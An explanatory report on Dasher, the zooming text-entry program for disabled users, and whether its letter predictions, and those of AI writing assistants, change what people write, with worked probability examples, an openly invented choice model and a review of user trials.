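# Does predictive text shape what people write? Dasher and AI writing assistants

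## What Dasher is and why it raises the question

Dasher is a free computer program for writing without a keyboard. The physicist David MacKay invented it at the University of Cambridge in 1997, and most of the people who depend on it cannot use an ordinary keyboard because of illness or injury. The writer steers a pointer through a display of letters that grow as the pointer nears them. A language model (a program that assigns a probability to each possible next letter, word or phrase, given the text so far) gives likelier letters more room, so likely text is quicker to write. This raises the question of whether the predictions change what people write or only how fast they write it. The same question applies to the many people who now write with other software that predicts their next words.

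### Writing by zooming

In the article *Dasher* (2004), MacKay explained the program with an imaginary library. It holds every possible book in alphabetical order on one enormous shelf, and writing a text means finding the book that contains exactly that text. Someone who wants to write "hello" goes to the h section, which is divided into the sections ha, hb, hc and so on. The writer enters he, then hel within it, and continues in the same way until reaching "hello".

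On the screen the shelf stands upright along the right-hand side. Each letter has a box, with "a" at the top and the space character after "z". Each box holds smaller boxes for the possible second letters, those hold boxes for the third, and so on until the boxes are too small to see. Pointing up or down chooses the part of the shelf to zoom in on. Pointing further right makes the zoom faster, and pointing left of centre zooms back out, which lets the writer undo a mistake. To write "hello", the writer points at "h" until its box is large enough to show the letters inside, then moves the pointer slightly towards "e", and so on. Often the end of a word takes almost no effort. In Ward and MacKay's *Script of Demonstration of Dasher*, the narrator has written "int" and is looking for the "r" when the whole word "introduction" comes into view, and one very small gesture finishes it.

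Each letter's box is sized in proportion to the letter's probability. At the start of a document the boxes are all roughly equal in size, with those for q, x and z slightly smaller. After an h, the vowels take up most of the space. If the model gave e a probability of 0.4 after h and x a probability of 0.001 (invented figures), the e box would be 400 times as tall as the x box. The writer could still choose x, but would have to zoom in much further to see and reach it.

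MacKay called the model behind these numbers "embarrassingly crude". It counts how often each sequence of one to six letters occurs in a sample of text, then combines the counts into a prediction. It has no dictionary or grammar. It also keeps counting as the user writes, so its predictions adapt to that person's phrasing.

In the demonstration script, the rules that turn pointer movements into zooming are the same whatever the letters are and whatever the model predicts. The model never moves the pointer, so it can influence the writer only through the sizes of the boxes, which determine how far away a text is and whether the writer can see it yet.

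### Text as a position on a line

The distance to a text can be measured in bits, the unit of information. A text to which the model gives probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, as much as the results of three coin tosses. MacKay used this measure to argue that keyboards are inefficient. One keypress on a keyboard of 64 characters can convey 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64, but he put the information content of English at only about 1 bit per character, so the typist does about six times the necessary work. He also objected that a finger can point with great precision, but a key registers only "up" or "down". Dasher's own model falls short of the ideal, at about 2 bits per character of English according to *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017).

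Dasher's design comes from arithmetic coding, a method of compressing text. The method turns a text into a position on a line from 0 to 1. Each possible first letter gets a stretch of the line as long as its probability. The possible second letters divide up each of those stretches in the same way, and so on. In general, the stretch for a string of letters is as long as the combined probability of all the texts that begin with that string (Kaifosh, 2010, *User interfaces and data entry with real time inverse arithmetic coding*). The less expected a letter is, the more it shrinks the stretch.

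Here is "hello", again with invented probabilities, picked to keep the arithmetic clean:

| Text so far | Probability of the latest letter | Bits so far | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1/16 | 4 | 0.43750 to 0.50000 |
| he | 1/4 | 6 | 0.45313 to 0.46875 |
| hel | 1/4 | 8 | 0.46094 to 0.46484 |
| hell | 1/4 | 10 | 0.46191 to 0.46289 |
| hello | 1/4 | 12 | 0.46240 to 0.46265 |

The probabilities multiply to 1/4096, which is 12 bits. Any number in the last stretch, say 0.4625, stands for "hello", and twelve binary digits (011101100110) are enough to identify the stretch. Five presses on the 64-character keyboard would be 30 bits.

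To decompress the text, a program with the same model takes the number 0.4625, finds that it lies in the h stretch, prints h, finds where it lies within that stretch, prints e, and continues. Dasher is this decompressor with a person supplying the number. The shelf on the screen is the line from 0 to 1, and the person zooms in to specify the number to more and more decimal places. Ward and MacKay (2002), in *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction*, therefore described their method as inverse arithmetic coding.

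Moving the pointer forward in Dasher always writes something, even if the user has nothing to say. A point picked at random on the line still spells out a text, and each text comes up with probability proportional to the length of its stretch. A user pointing at random would therefore tend to produce strings typical of the model's training text.

### Where it came from and who uses it

MacKay had the idea for Dasher on a bus to Denver airport, while discussing with Mike Lewicki how to build an interface around an input device the size of one button, or around eye gaze alone. According to the Inference Group, MacKay's research group at Cambridge, Lewicki suggested the name and taught MacKay enough of a programming language that he had a primitive zooming display running by the time they arrived. A first prototype followed within another week, and from January 1998 MacKay used it every year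 to teach students arithmetic coding. The group's *History of Dasher* says that David Ward turned the prototype into working software for his PhD between 1998 and 2002, and that Alan Blackwell, a lecturer in the university's Computer Laboratory, helped design the experiments. MacKay, Ward and Blackwell published the system in 2000.

*The Reactive Keyboard* (Witten, Cleary and Darragh, 1983) proposed a predecessor to Dasher, a device with no fixed keyboard that would show predictions of the user's next text and let the user pick one with a pointer. Like Dasher's, its model adapted to the text as the user entered it. *Adaptive Predictive Text Generation and the Reactive Keyboard* (1989), a thesis on communication aids for physically disabled people, already states Dasher's principle of making the more likely pieces of language faster to select. Cleary and Witten also devised the text-prediction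 method that Dasher's model uses. MacKay added the continuous display. The Reactive Keyboard offered a menu of candidates ordered by popularity, whereas Dasher's display has a place for every possible text.

People can steer Dasher with almost any signal they can control. In tests reported in *Dasher* (Ward, Blackwell and MacKay, 2002), beginners using a mouse reached about 20 words a minute after an hour's practice, and experienced users reached about 34. Ward and MacKay measured up to 25 words a minute with an eye-tracker, a camera system that follows the user's gaze. An on-screen keyboard controlled by the same tracker reached 15 words a minute, with about five times the error rate. In *Efficient Communication by Breathing* (Shorrock, Ball and MacKay, 2005), an expert wrote 15 words a minute by breath alone, using a belt that senses lung volume. Other versions need only one or two buttons.

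These figures show that Dasher is fast for people with few alternatives. The eye-tracker test used text from Jane Austen's *Emma*, and the model had trained on other passages of the novel, which presumably raised the speeds. The figures don't show whether Dasher influences what people write, because participants in both the mouse and eye-tracker tests took dictation and so had no wording to choose.

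The people who do compose freely with Dasher often have no good substitute for it. The University of Cambridge's account of the project's impact counted more than 120,000 downloads from the group's website. It also quoted an accessibility specialist at the software company Oracle, who had installed Dasher for an acquaintance with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, and said the man was soon communicating much faster with his wife and family. *Dasher for iOS* (2017), from Ace Centre, a British charity for people who need communication aids, mentions users who do all their writing with Dasher, from text messages to a university thesis. One of them, Leo Colins, had used it all through school and university when an Apple system update threatened to stop it working. The charity paid for the repair out of donations.

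People can still download and use Dasher, but its development has mostly stalled. Ace Centre's *Announcing Dasher-v6* (2020) describes the original project as largely dormant after version 4.11 in March 2010. Work restarted in 2016 and led to version 5. Ada Majorek, a Google employee with ALS who wrote with Dasher, contributed a great deal to that version before her death. Volunteers began a complete rebuild, version 6, in 2019. In 2026 the Ace Centre still looks after the code, but the newest entry on its *Dasher v6* site is a developer update from June 2020, and its *About Dasher* still calls version 6 an early prototype.

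### A co-author's worry

Blackwell returned to Dasher two decades after those first experiments, in a lecture on 2 February 2021 for the University of Cambridge's *Interaction with Machine Learning* course. The lecture was about "mixed initiative" interfaces, in which the person and the program both influence what happens next. Blackwell (2021), *Mixed Initiative Interaction*, uses Dasher as the classic illustration. On one slide, Blackwell wrote that Dasher keeps generating text unless the user stops it, and that it steers the user toward the most likely sequences from its training data, to which he added "(plagiarism?)". He also wrote that it "takes serious effort to say something unlikely", and asked the students to imagine Dasher running on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released the year before. His 2019 slides for the same lecture include a demonstration of Dasher at this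 point but none of these remarks, so GPT-3 may well have prompted them.

Blackwell offered no data to support the few words on his slide. The slide also wrongly calls Dasher the first predictive text system to use machine learning, though the Reactive Keyboard was fourteen years older. Still, he helped to test the program and knows how it behaves, and his remark about effort is not in dispute. Ward and MacKay made the same point in their demonstration, where they wrote "kournikova" as an example of an improbable string that takes longer to select. MacKay advertised this as a virtue because it makes spelling mistakes less likely. But the size of a box depends only on probability, so Dasher shrinks the boxes for original turns of phrase as well as misspellings, since both are improbable.

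Saying that Dasher steers people is a stronger claim than saying that it makes some words take more effort, though. The demonstrators who wanted to write "kournikova" did so, and the small boxes slowed them by some seconds without changing the text. From here on, steering means any change that an interface's predictions cause in what a person writes, whether or not anyone intended it. Dasher steers only if someone writes different words because those words were nearer or already in view. That is plausible, especially for a user who is tired or hasn't quite settled on a phrasing, but it doesn't follow from the sizes of the boxes alone.

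Speed is a practical obstacle to putting GPT-3 inside Dasher. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes Dasher as still using its old letter-counting model, and points out that a replacement would have to predict fast enough for Dasher to draw many possible continuations at once. Large language models reached writers instead through AI writing assistants, which propose words, sentences or revisions while a person writes.

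Blackwell's slide leads to two claims that need separate tests. The first is that Dasher steers its users. Anyone can calculate exactly how much harder its display makes one wording than another, but not how users respond to that difference, which the dictation tests didn't measure. The second claim is that AI writing assistants steer in the same way, and that writers don't notice. An assistant usually shows a finished phrase to accept or ignore and leaves every key as easy to press as before, so if it does steer, it may do so quite differently. Writers may also notice and not mind. Calculations about Dasher can't test this second claim, which needs experiments on people writing with assistants.

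## How letter probabilities make some texts slower to write

A text's probability and the user's writing speed determine roughly how long the text takes to write in Dasher. Less probable texts take longer. Their boxes may also be too small to see, and while the writer looks for them the display keeps moving, usually towards something more probable. This section covers the delay first because it can be calculated.

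### From probability to seconds

A text with probability *p* takes up a fraction *p* of the shelf. To write it, the user has to zoom in until that stretch roughly fills the display, which means magnifying the shelf 1/*p* times. Each doubling of the scale is worth one bit, so a text with a probability of 1/8 needs three doublings. Dasher's speed setting uses the same unit: at one bit per second, the display doubles in scale every second. For a user who gets through *R* bits per second,

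time in seconds = −log₂ *p* / *R*

Two wordings of a sentence share everything up to the point where they part, so the shared beginning cancels out when we compare them. What remains is the time cost, the extra seconds an interface demands for one wording rather than another. If the model gives the likelier wording a probability of *q*₁ at that point and the other a probability of *q*₂,

time cost = log₂(*q*₁/*q*₂) / *R*

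The choice of word also affects the predictions for the letters that follow, but only briefly, because Dasher's standard model predicts each letter from only the previous five.

*R*, in bits per second, can be calculated from the user's writing speed. By convention a word is five characters, including spaces, and Dasher's model uses about 2 bits per character. An expert writing 34 words a minute with a mouse therefore conveys 34 × 5 × 2 = 340 bits a minute, or 5.7 per second. The expert who wrote by breath alone for Shorrock and colleagues, at 15 words a minute, conveyed 2.5 bits per second. If the model gives one word a probability of 1/4 and another 1/64, the first takes 2 bits to write and the second takes 6. The second word therefore takes the mouse user 0.7 seconds longer and the breath user 1.6 seconds longer.

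The slower the user, the more extra time an unlikely text takes. *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (2022) cites a pilot test in which one expert wrote 10 words a minute with a single button. Felton, Lewis and colleagues (2007) had five able-bodied people steer Dasher by imagining movements, such as clenching a fist, while electrodes on the scalp picked up their brain signals. The researchers set the zoom speed to 0.21 bits per second for that task, and to 1.0, a typical beginner's speed, when the same people used a mouse.

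| User | Bits per second | Extra time for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with a mouse | 5.7 | 0.7 seconds |
| Expert writing by breath | 2.5 | 1.6 seconds |
| Expert with one button | 1.7 | 2.4 seconds |
| Beginner with a mouse | 1.0 | 4 seconds |
| Beginner using brain signals | 0.21 | 19 seconds |

The last two rows use zoom settings, which cap the rate, so the real delays would have been longer. A higher setting doesn't guarantee a higher rate. In the 2014 trial described in *An Evaluation of Dasher with a High-Performance Language Model* (Rough, Vertanen and Kristensson), one participant raised the zoom speed above 6 bits per second and still wrote more slowly than average.

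Felton and colleagues also noticed that Dasher made "headache" easier to write than "head hurts", which means nearly the same thing. They had trained Dasher on more than 200 common short phrases, some of them similar to one another, and "head hurts" was one of the six phrases they asked people to write. Someone with a headache and no instructions might well have written "headache" instead, but the participants wrote "head hurts" as instructed and spent longer on it.

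The formula assumes competent steering, so it doesn't always fit beginners. Felton and colleagues found that the time to write a phrase depended, as expected, on its length and the number of competing phrases, but also on its first letter, because the pointer starts level with "m". Etikikota and Meena (2024), in *Predictive Tree-based Virtual Keyboard for Improved Gaze Typing*, had sixteen beginners copy two fragments of sixteen characters each. They took "and tell us poor" from Dasher's training text and made up "A Demand to know" themselves. The fragment from the training text should have been quicker to write, but it was only slightly quicker with a mouse (about 10 letters a minute against 9) and was slower with an eye-tracker (about 5 against 7). People writing one word a minute presumably spend most of their time on steering mistakes, which can easily outweigh a difference of a few bits.

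### Reachable but out of sight

Dasher users can write any text made up of the available characters, whatever the program predicts. Even when a letter's box is too small to see, the user can reach it by zooming in at the right place in the alphabet, as Rough and colleagues explain. The only hard limit is the list of available characters, which is set in a file the user can edit, according to MacKay's *Dasher Manual* (2006).

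The predictions do narrow the set of texts in view. The screen in Rough and colleagues' trials was 768 pixels high. If a box must be 10 pixels tall for its letter to be readable, a continuation is legible from the user's current position only if its probability is at least about 1/77 (6.3 bits). Since the boxes for different continuations can't overlap, at most 76 of the unlimited number of continuations can be legible at once. At 2 bits per character, the user sees about three letters ahead in ordinary text. The box for a letter with a probability of 0.001 would be less than one pixel tall. Boxes shrink in width as well as height, so, as Kaifosh points out, their area falls with the square of the probability. The word with a probability of 1/64 gets a sixteenth of the height of the word at 1/4, and 1/256 of the area.

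MacKay's manual gives beginners an example. The user wants to write "I once had a whim" and has reached "I once ha". The screen shows several small d's but not the right one, so the user has to infer its position from the a, b and c above it. Beginners often rush towards one of the visible d's and end up writing "head", "heard" or "hedge". The display has changed the word they write, but the change is unlikely to last because anybody would notice "I once head".

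Visibility probably matters more to someone who hasn't decided what to write. The manual also shows the screen of a user partway through the word "objection", with "objective", "objects" and "object oriented" within easy reach. A user who wants "objection" can ignore these, but one with only a rough idea of the sentence sees three other ways to continue it, which are easy to see because they were common in the text the model learned from. A word that would suit the sentence better might be too small to notice. The extra writing time doesn't capture this effect, because the formula compares wordings that the writer already has in mind.

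### What happens during a pause

In Dasher's usual mode, a user who hesitates with the pointer right of centre keeps writing, and mostly writes likely text. At 2.5 bits per second, the breath user who hesitates for three seconds writes 7.5 bits, or nearly four letters of typical text.

MacKay compared using Dasher to driving, and told beginners not to drive forwards until they had worked out where they wanted to go. A mouse user can follow that advice by clicking to stop, or by resting the pointer at the centre. The advice is harder to follow in the one-dimensional mode, which people use when they can control only one signal, such as their breath. In this mode, the user sets the forward speed in advance and can only change direction or, at the extremes, zoom back out. Felton and colleagues found that participants struggled with the sustained attention this takes. They had to hold the pointer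 steady or keep correcting it until the phrase was finished, even when the first letters had brought the whole phrase into view.

Deleting text in Dasher also takes time. Beginners in Etikikota and Meena's study needed more than four seconds to delete a letter in Dasher with a mouse, against 1.4 seconds on the researchers' own keyboard. Some participants in Rough and colleagues' study also complained that it was hard to find the way back. A writer who drifts into an unintended but acceptable word can therefore keep it without losing any time, or spend several seconds deleting it and several more finding the intended one.

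Drift changes the finished text only if the writer misses it or lets it stand, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. In *Press Information*, MacKay (2002) wrote that his team hadn't formally investigated whether accidentally chosen words might change the meaning of a sentence, but he thought a user would notice a wrong word because it stays on the screen. He also printed two passages he had written by eye-tracker from dictation, and could find only two errors in each. One had a missing space and a misspelling of "necessary". The other lacked the words "with her", though the sentence reads well without them. We can't tell from two passages by the inventor whether a dropped phrase like that comes from drift or a lapse of memory.

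### When a delay changes the choice

A simple choice model, invented for this report, illustrates how much a writer's wording could change when some phrasings take longer to write. Nobody has fitted the model to real Dasher users.

Suppose that a writer weighs how much they like a wording against how long it takes. Each wording has a value *v* to them, and each second of writing costs them *c* in the same units. People aren't perfectly consistent, so let *τ* measure how loosely their choices follow the balance of value and cost. When *τ* is close to zero the writer always picks the better option, and when it is very large they pick almost at random. A standard formula for choices of this kind makes the chance of a wording proportional to

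exp((*v* − *c* × time) / *τ*)

The time is −log₂ *q* / *R*, where *q* is the probability the language model gives the wording. That is the same as −ln *q* / (*R* ln 2). Putting it into the formula gives

chance of a wording ∝ *w* × *q*^*β*, where *β* = *c* / (*Rτ* ln 2)

Here *w* = exp(*v*/*τ*) is the preference weight. If every wording took equally long to write, the writer would choose each one in proportion to its weight. The pull strength *β* is how strongly the model's probabilities influence the writer's choice. It is larger for more impatient writers (larger *c*) and smaller for faster ones (larger *R*).

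Suppose a writer likes "big" and "large" equally, but a language model makes "big" four times as probable as "large". With a pull strength of 0.5, the model multiplies the writer's odds of choosing "big" by 4^0.5 = 2, so the writer chooses it 67% of the time instead of 50%. With a pull strength of 1, the writer chooses "big" 80% of the time, which matches the model's 4 to 1 ratio.

Suppose the 67% belongs to the breath user, for whom "large" takes 0.8 seconds longer. A mouse expert with the same impatience and consistency would have a pull strength of 0.22 and would choose "big" 58% of the time. At the speed of the brain-signal users, "large" takes 9.5 seconds longer, the pull strength is about 6, and the writer almost never chooses it. That last figure extrapolates a long way from a toy model, but it is believable that slower writing pushes people further toward the quicker word. Felton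 and colleagues note that people who have difficulty communicating often let minor requests go, such as having the television turned off or saying that they feel cold, because communicating is such a burden. If the effort can keep them from making a request, it can surely also affect which adjective they choose.

The obvious objection is the one that "kournikova" illustrated: Dasher slows a writer who has already settled on a word, but doesn't steer them. The choice model gives the same result. This table shows how often a writer picks "big" when the language model favours it by 4 to 1:

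| Writer's own preference | No pull | Pull strength 0.5 | Pull strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| "large" by 4 to 1 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| "large" by 20 to 1 | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| "large" by 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The objection is right about the bottom row, which covers a good deal of writing. Nobody writes "Tuesday" for "Thursday" to save a second. Dasher's overall influence therefore depends on how much of the wording is still undecided when the writer reaches it. Names, numbers and the main point of a message are usually fixed by then, but adjectives, linking phrases and the openings of sentences often aren't.

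Writers may not be good judges of whether Dasher's predictions influence their wording. One early user, whose comment MacKay reprinted in the manual, said that Dasher "almost seems to be reading My mind". A writer would have that feeling if Dasher predicted accurately, but perhaps also if they took up a phrase from the screen a moment before forming their own.

The pull strength of any real Dasher user is unknown and could be zero. The choice model leaves out visibility and drift, which could steer even a writer who doesn't mind the delay. It also treats the language model's probabilities as fixed, while Dasher's standard model keeps learning from what the user writes.

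### What the trials measured

Researchers have tested Dasher repeatedly, nearly always for speed and accuracy. In the first trial, Ward, Blackwell and MacKay gave ten volunteers twelve five-minute exercises of dictation from *Emma*, with keyboard exercises in between, and recorded how fast they wrote and what percentage of the words were wrong. Rough and colleagues criticised the eye-tracking tests that followed as too short, too small or lacking a proper comparison. Ward and MacKay, for instance, were two of the four users in their own test. One of them reached the well-known figure of 25 words a minute, while the two novices reached about 12 and 14.

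Rough and colleagues ran two larger trials. In the first, nine students who had never used an eye-tracker saw and heard a sentence from a real mobile email, memorised it, and wrote it as quickly and accurately as they could. They did this in nine ten-minute sessions with Dasher and nine with an on-screen keyboard whose keys they pressed by staring at them for one second. The paper's headline figures are 12.6 words a minute with Dasher and 6.0 with the keyboard. Participants also rated Dasher as less effort and less frustrating. In the second trial, twelve people had longer sessions and could adjust the speed of both systems. They finished at 14.2 words a minute with Dasher and 7.0 with the keyboard.

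Dasher's advantage over gaze keyboards may be smaller than this suggests. Majaranta (2009) reported that novices who could adjust how long they had to stare at each key reached 19.9 words a minute by their tenth session, slightly more than the 17.3 reached with Dasher in a similar study. Rough and colleagues warn against comparing speeds across experiments with different people, equipment and texts, and two of the studies they discuss used Finnish. Still, a person with a fast alternative has less reason to settle for the text that Dasher makes easy to write.

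The error rates are decent evidence for the objection that Dasher doesn't steer people whose words are already fixed, though the researchers collected them for another purpose. By the last session of the first trial, 1.7% of characters were wrong with Dasher and 2.2% with the keyboard. In the second trial the figures were 3.3% and 4.0%. Neither difference was significant. Rough and colleagues had replaced Dasher's learning model with a fixed one, trained on 94 million sentences from Twitter, so the boxes strongly favoured ordinary phrasing throughout. Participants still reproduced nearly all of what they had memorised.

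The error rate counts the fewest letters you would have to change, add or remove to recover the original sentence. A participant who memorised "a large order" and wrote "a big order" would have scored four wrong characters, the same as for four scattered slips. Rough and colleagues reported totals, so we can't tell from their figures whether the mistakes made with Dasher tended towards more likely words.

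Copying tasks, like dictation, can't show whether a program steers people's wording, because participants don't choose the words. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) explain in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task* that researchers have everyone write the same text so that differences in vocabulary and thinking time don't affect the comparison of speeds. They add that copying tasks suit Dasher badly because it needs constant visual attention, and participants who look away to reread the sentence lose track of the display. They wrote that tasks in which people make up their own text were rare, and the only earlier example they mentioned was a study of speech recognition.

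No published study appears to have examined what people write when they compose freely with Dasher. Etikikota and Meena were still using preset sentences in 2024. The available evidence is testimony from users. Paul, a 23-year-old with cerebral palsy, wrote the final thesis for his business and computing degree with Dasher and found it about four times as fast as his on-screen keyboard. Alex Churchill, whose repetitive strain injury made typing painful, had used it for almost everything for six months, including emails and some programming. Bryan, who had lost his speech to ALS, depended on it for all his communication. They were delighted with it, and there is no reason to doubt them. But nobody compared their texts with what they would have written by other means, and they could hardly have made that comparison themselves.

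A proper study looks feasible. Vertanen and Kristensson recruited 200 people online and asked them to invent short messages on ordinary keyboards, which they did readily and with only a modest loss of speed. When participants were asked to imagine that they could no longer speak or type and were using a communication aid, they wrote shorter messages, even though they were using the same keyboards. This could be due to role-play, or to a habit of saying less when every word seems to take a lot of effort.

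The main difficulty in studying steering is that plain wording alone doesn't show that predictions influenced the writer. *Enhancing the Composition Task in Text Entry Studies*, by Gaines, Kristensson and Vertanen, warns that people composing text for experiments may gravitate towards simple text made of common words, whatever system they use. One way to separate that tendency from the effect of the predictions would be to give the same people similar prompts under two language models, one favouring "big" over "large" by 4 to 1 and the other favouring "large" by the same ratio, with many such pairs of words. With a pull strength of 0.5 and no preference of their own, participants would choose "big" 67% of the time under the first model and 33% under the second. A few dozen independent choices under each model would be enough to detect that gap. For comparison, participants in Rough and colleagues'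 two trials wrote more than 7,500 sentences.

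## What happens when Dasher learns from its user

Dasher's adaptive model updates its probabilities from its user's text, so someone who prefers "large" to "big" will gradually find "large" easier to write. This corrects one kind of steering, but if the predictions have any effect on the user's wording, Dasher is learning from text that it has already influenced.

### How the model counts

Dasher's letter-counting method is prediction by partial matching (PPM), which Cleary and Witten published in 1984 for compressing text. When a user has written "I once ha", the program looks up which letters have followed "ce ha", then "e ha", " ha", "ha" and "a", and finally how common each letter is overall. The longest context is the most informative, but the program may have recorded it only once, or never. The shortest has thousands of examples but barely narrows down what comes next.

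PPM blends the predictions from all of them. It also has to reserve some probability for letters that have never followed a given context, since a letter with zero probability would have no box and nobody could write it. One rule does both jobs. It takes a fixed amount off the count of every letter seen in a context, and leaves the next shorter context to share out the total. In PPM-D, the variant that Rough and colleagues say Dasher uses, the deduction is half a count. Steinruecken, Ghahramani and MacKay, in *Improving PPM with dynamic parameter updates*, give a general formula for the blend, which with that deduction becomes

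P(letter after context) = (*c* − ½)/*n* + (*u*/2*n*) × P(letter after shorter context)

Here *c* is the number of times the letter has followed the context, *n* is the total count for all letters in that context, and *u* is the number of different letters seen there. For a letter that has never followed the context, only the second term contributes.

### Writing "thx" for the first time

Roark and Gutkin (2022), in *Design principles of an open-source language modeling microservice package*, give the example of a user who writes "Thx" for "Thanks". Imagine a toy Dasher that looks back two letters at most, ignores capitals, and has learned from 250 characters of text without a "thx" in them. The counts are invented:

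| | Before "thx" | After one "thx" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters counted after "th" | e 7, a 2, i 1 | e 7, a 2, i 1, x 1 |
| Letters counted after "h" | e 7, a 6, i 4, o 3 | e 7, a 6, i 4, o 3, x 1 |
| x among all characters | 1 in 250 | 2 in 253 |
| Probability of x after "th" | 0.00006 | 0.050 |
| Bits needed for the x | 14.0 | 4.3 |

Before the user writes "thx", x has followed neither "th" nor "h". Its probability is the share set aside after "th", times the share set aside after "h", times its overall frequency, or 3/20 × 4/40 × 1/250 = 0.00006. Once the user has written "thx", x has its own count after "th", which contributes ½ ÷ 11 = 0.045, and the shorter contexts bring the total to 0.050. The next x after "th" therefore takes 9.7 fewer bits, which saves the breath user 3.9 seconds and the mouse expert 1.7. Writing "thx" a second time saves only about 1.4 bits more.

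When learning enlarges one letter's box, the boxes for other letters shrink, because they all divide a fixed height. The probability of e after "th" falls from 0.70 to 0.65, so writing "the" takes about 0.1 bits more.

The project's website said that a new word would be easier to write after a single use, and Joyce (2003), in *Dashing along*, an article based on an interview with MacKay, reported that unusual technical words soon become as easy to enter as common ones. How soon depends on how often the word's opening letters have already appeared. The real Dasher starts with far more text than the toy. If its count after "th" were 5,000, one "thx" would give x a probability of only about 1/10,000 from that context, and x would need about 260 uses to reach the toy's 1/20. Longer contexts would speed this up if "thx" always followed the same few characters. Dasher learns a friend's unusual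 name much faster. If the user has written "Zofia" once and nothing else has ever begun with "Zofi", the final "a" takes up at least half the height of the display the next time.

### Other people's text and the user's own

New users start with predictions based on other people's writing. In the Inference Group's *Making the Training Text*, MacKay describes collecting far more English than he needed and using a program to pick sentences that contained the 2,000 most frequent words, so that each word would appear several times in varied contexts. He advised against using just one or two novels, because names like Emma and Alice would come up too often. Rough and colleagues put the British English version of the resulting file at only 55,000 words, so the starting odds between "big" and "large" depend partly on which sentences the program selected.

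According to the Dasher project's guide *Personalizing Dasher*, Dasher saves everything the user writes in a personal file, and reads that file along with the supplied text the next time it starts. The guide recommends adding documents the user wrote earlier, with their "pet phrases" and friends' names, or even replacing the supplied text with those documents. Users can also open the personal file and delete things from it.

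A word the user writes adds as much to the counts as a word in the supplied file. Someone who writes 500 words a day matches the 55,000 supplied words after 110 days. If a context doesn't appear in the supplied text, all of its counts come from the user's own writing, starting the first time they use it.

Learning makes Dasher's predictions noticeably better. Rough and colleagues ran its model through 1,347 sentences that employees of the energy company Enron had written on their phones. The model needed about 2.5 bits per character without learning and about 2.2 with it, which saves the breath user nearly six seconds on a 50-character sentence. After about 900 sentences, the learning model predicted as well as the researchers' fixed model, which they had trained on roughly 10,000 times as much text as Dasher's starting file contains. Since the sentences came from more than one employee,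 some of the gain presumably reflects how people at Enron wrote emails rather than any one person's habits.

Roark and Gutkin tested one writer at a time, using emails from 45 Enron employees. They took two fixed models trained on Wikipedia and added a PPM model that learned only from the person whose emails it was predicting. With the three models weighted equally, predictions were worse at first and substantially better by the end. The personal model alone did far worse than any of the combinations. So people have habits worth learning, but most of what makes their text predictable is common to other writers too.

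Learning also helps other text-entry systems. In *Language Modeling and Predictive Text Entry for AAC* (augmentative and alternative communication, the field of communication aids), Vertanen reports a simulation of a touchscreen keyboard with word predictions. After learning from a person's first 30 days of emails, the keyboard could have saved 45.7% of their later keystrokes, compared with 42.1% without learning. It learned by keeping a simple store of recent words. In *Language Model Personalization for Improved Touchscreen Typing*, Adhikary and Vertanen (2023) got better results with PPM and neural networks than with this kind of store.

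All these tests replayed emails that people had already written on other devices, so they can measure how well a model predicts someone's writing but not whether its predictions change what that person writes. Vertanen lists the actual impact on users as an open question and says answering it would take a long study in a real-world setting.

### The loop

Dasher is programmed to adjust its predictions to what the user writes. Those predictions may in turn change what the user writes, creating a feedback loop, but no one has measured this effect in Dasher. The evidence for it comes from other predictive systems. For example, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (Arnold, 2020) found that people's text reflected the biases of the system they wrote it with.

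The choice model can illustrate what would happen if both halves were real. For two wordings, it says that

odds of choosing = own odds × (language model's odds)^*β*

where the own odds are those the writer would have if both wordings took equally long. Suppose a writer prefers "large" to "big" by 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5, and has a pull strength *β* of 0.5. If the language model starts out neutral, the writer chooses "large" 60% of the time. Once the language model has learned those odds, the writer's odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5^0.5 = 1.84, or 65%. The language model learns that too, and the figure goes to 67%, then 68%, and settles at 69%.

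It settles where the writer's odds and the language model's odds are the same. Taking logarithms, that means

log-odds = own log-odds + *β* × log-odds

and therefore

log-odds = own log-odds / (1 − *β*)

With a pull strength of 0.5 the writer's log-odds double, and with 0.8 they grow fivefold:

| Writer's own preference | Pull strength 0.2 | Pull strength 0.5 | Pull strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
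| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 62% | 69% | 88% |
| 75/25 | 80% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 90/10 | 94% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The writer's favourite stays the favourite, but the alternatives become rarer. Dasher's performance figures would look good while this happened, because a choice between two words carries 0.97 bits when the writer splits 60/40 but only 0.52 bits when the split is 88/12. If a user's text takes fewer bits per character each month, that could mean Dasher has got better at predicting the user or that the user has become more predictable.

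At a pull strength of 1 or more, the starting point matters as well as the preference. At exactly 1, a writer with no preference keeps reproducing whatever ratio the early choices produced. Above 1, an early lead can grow until it overrides a preference. If the same 60/40 writer has a pull strength of 1.5, and the language model starts out giving "big" more than 2.25 times the probability of "large", the writer chooses "big" even more often than the model predicted, and the model then raises its prediction. The writer ends up almost always using the word they like less. PPM's reserve for rarely seen letters keeps "large" available, but writing it would take extra effort that this writer would seldom make.

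In the invented example from the previous section, the breath user had a pull strength of 0.5 at 2.5 bits per second. Someone equally impatient and consistent would reach a pull strength of 1 at 1.25 bits per second. Expert one-button users are a little faster than that, and the people who steered by brain signals were much slower. So if lock-in happens to anyone, it probably happens to the people who find writing hardest.

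### How long it would take

Those settled figures apply only once the language model has finished adapting to the writer. Dasher's counts never expire, so the supplied text keeps influencing the predictions, and the model can adapt very slowly.

Suppose the supplied text favours "big" over "large" by 4 to 1, and the writer has a 60/40 preference for "large" and a pull strength of 0.5. At first they write "large" only 43% of the time. As Dasher learns from their choices, the language model's odds move towards even. Once the odds are even, the pull disappears and the writer chooses "large" 60% of the time. According to the choice model, this happens after the writer has made the choice a little over five times for each time it occurs in the supplied text. Without any pull, three times would be enough. The pull slows this down because the writer chooses "big" more often than they otherwise would,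 and Dasher learns from those choices too.

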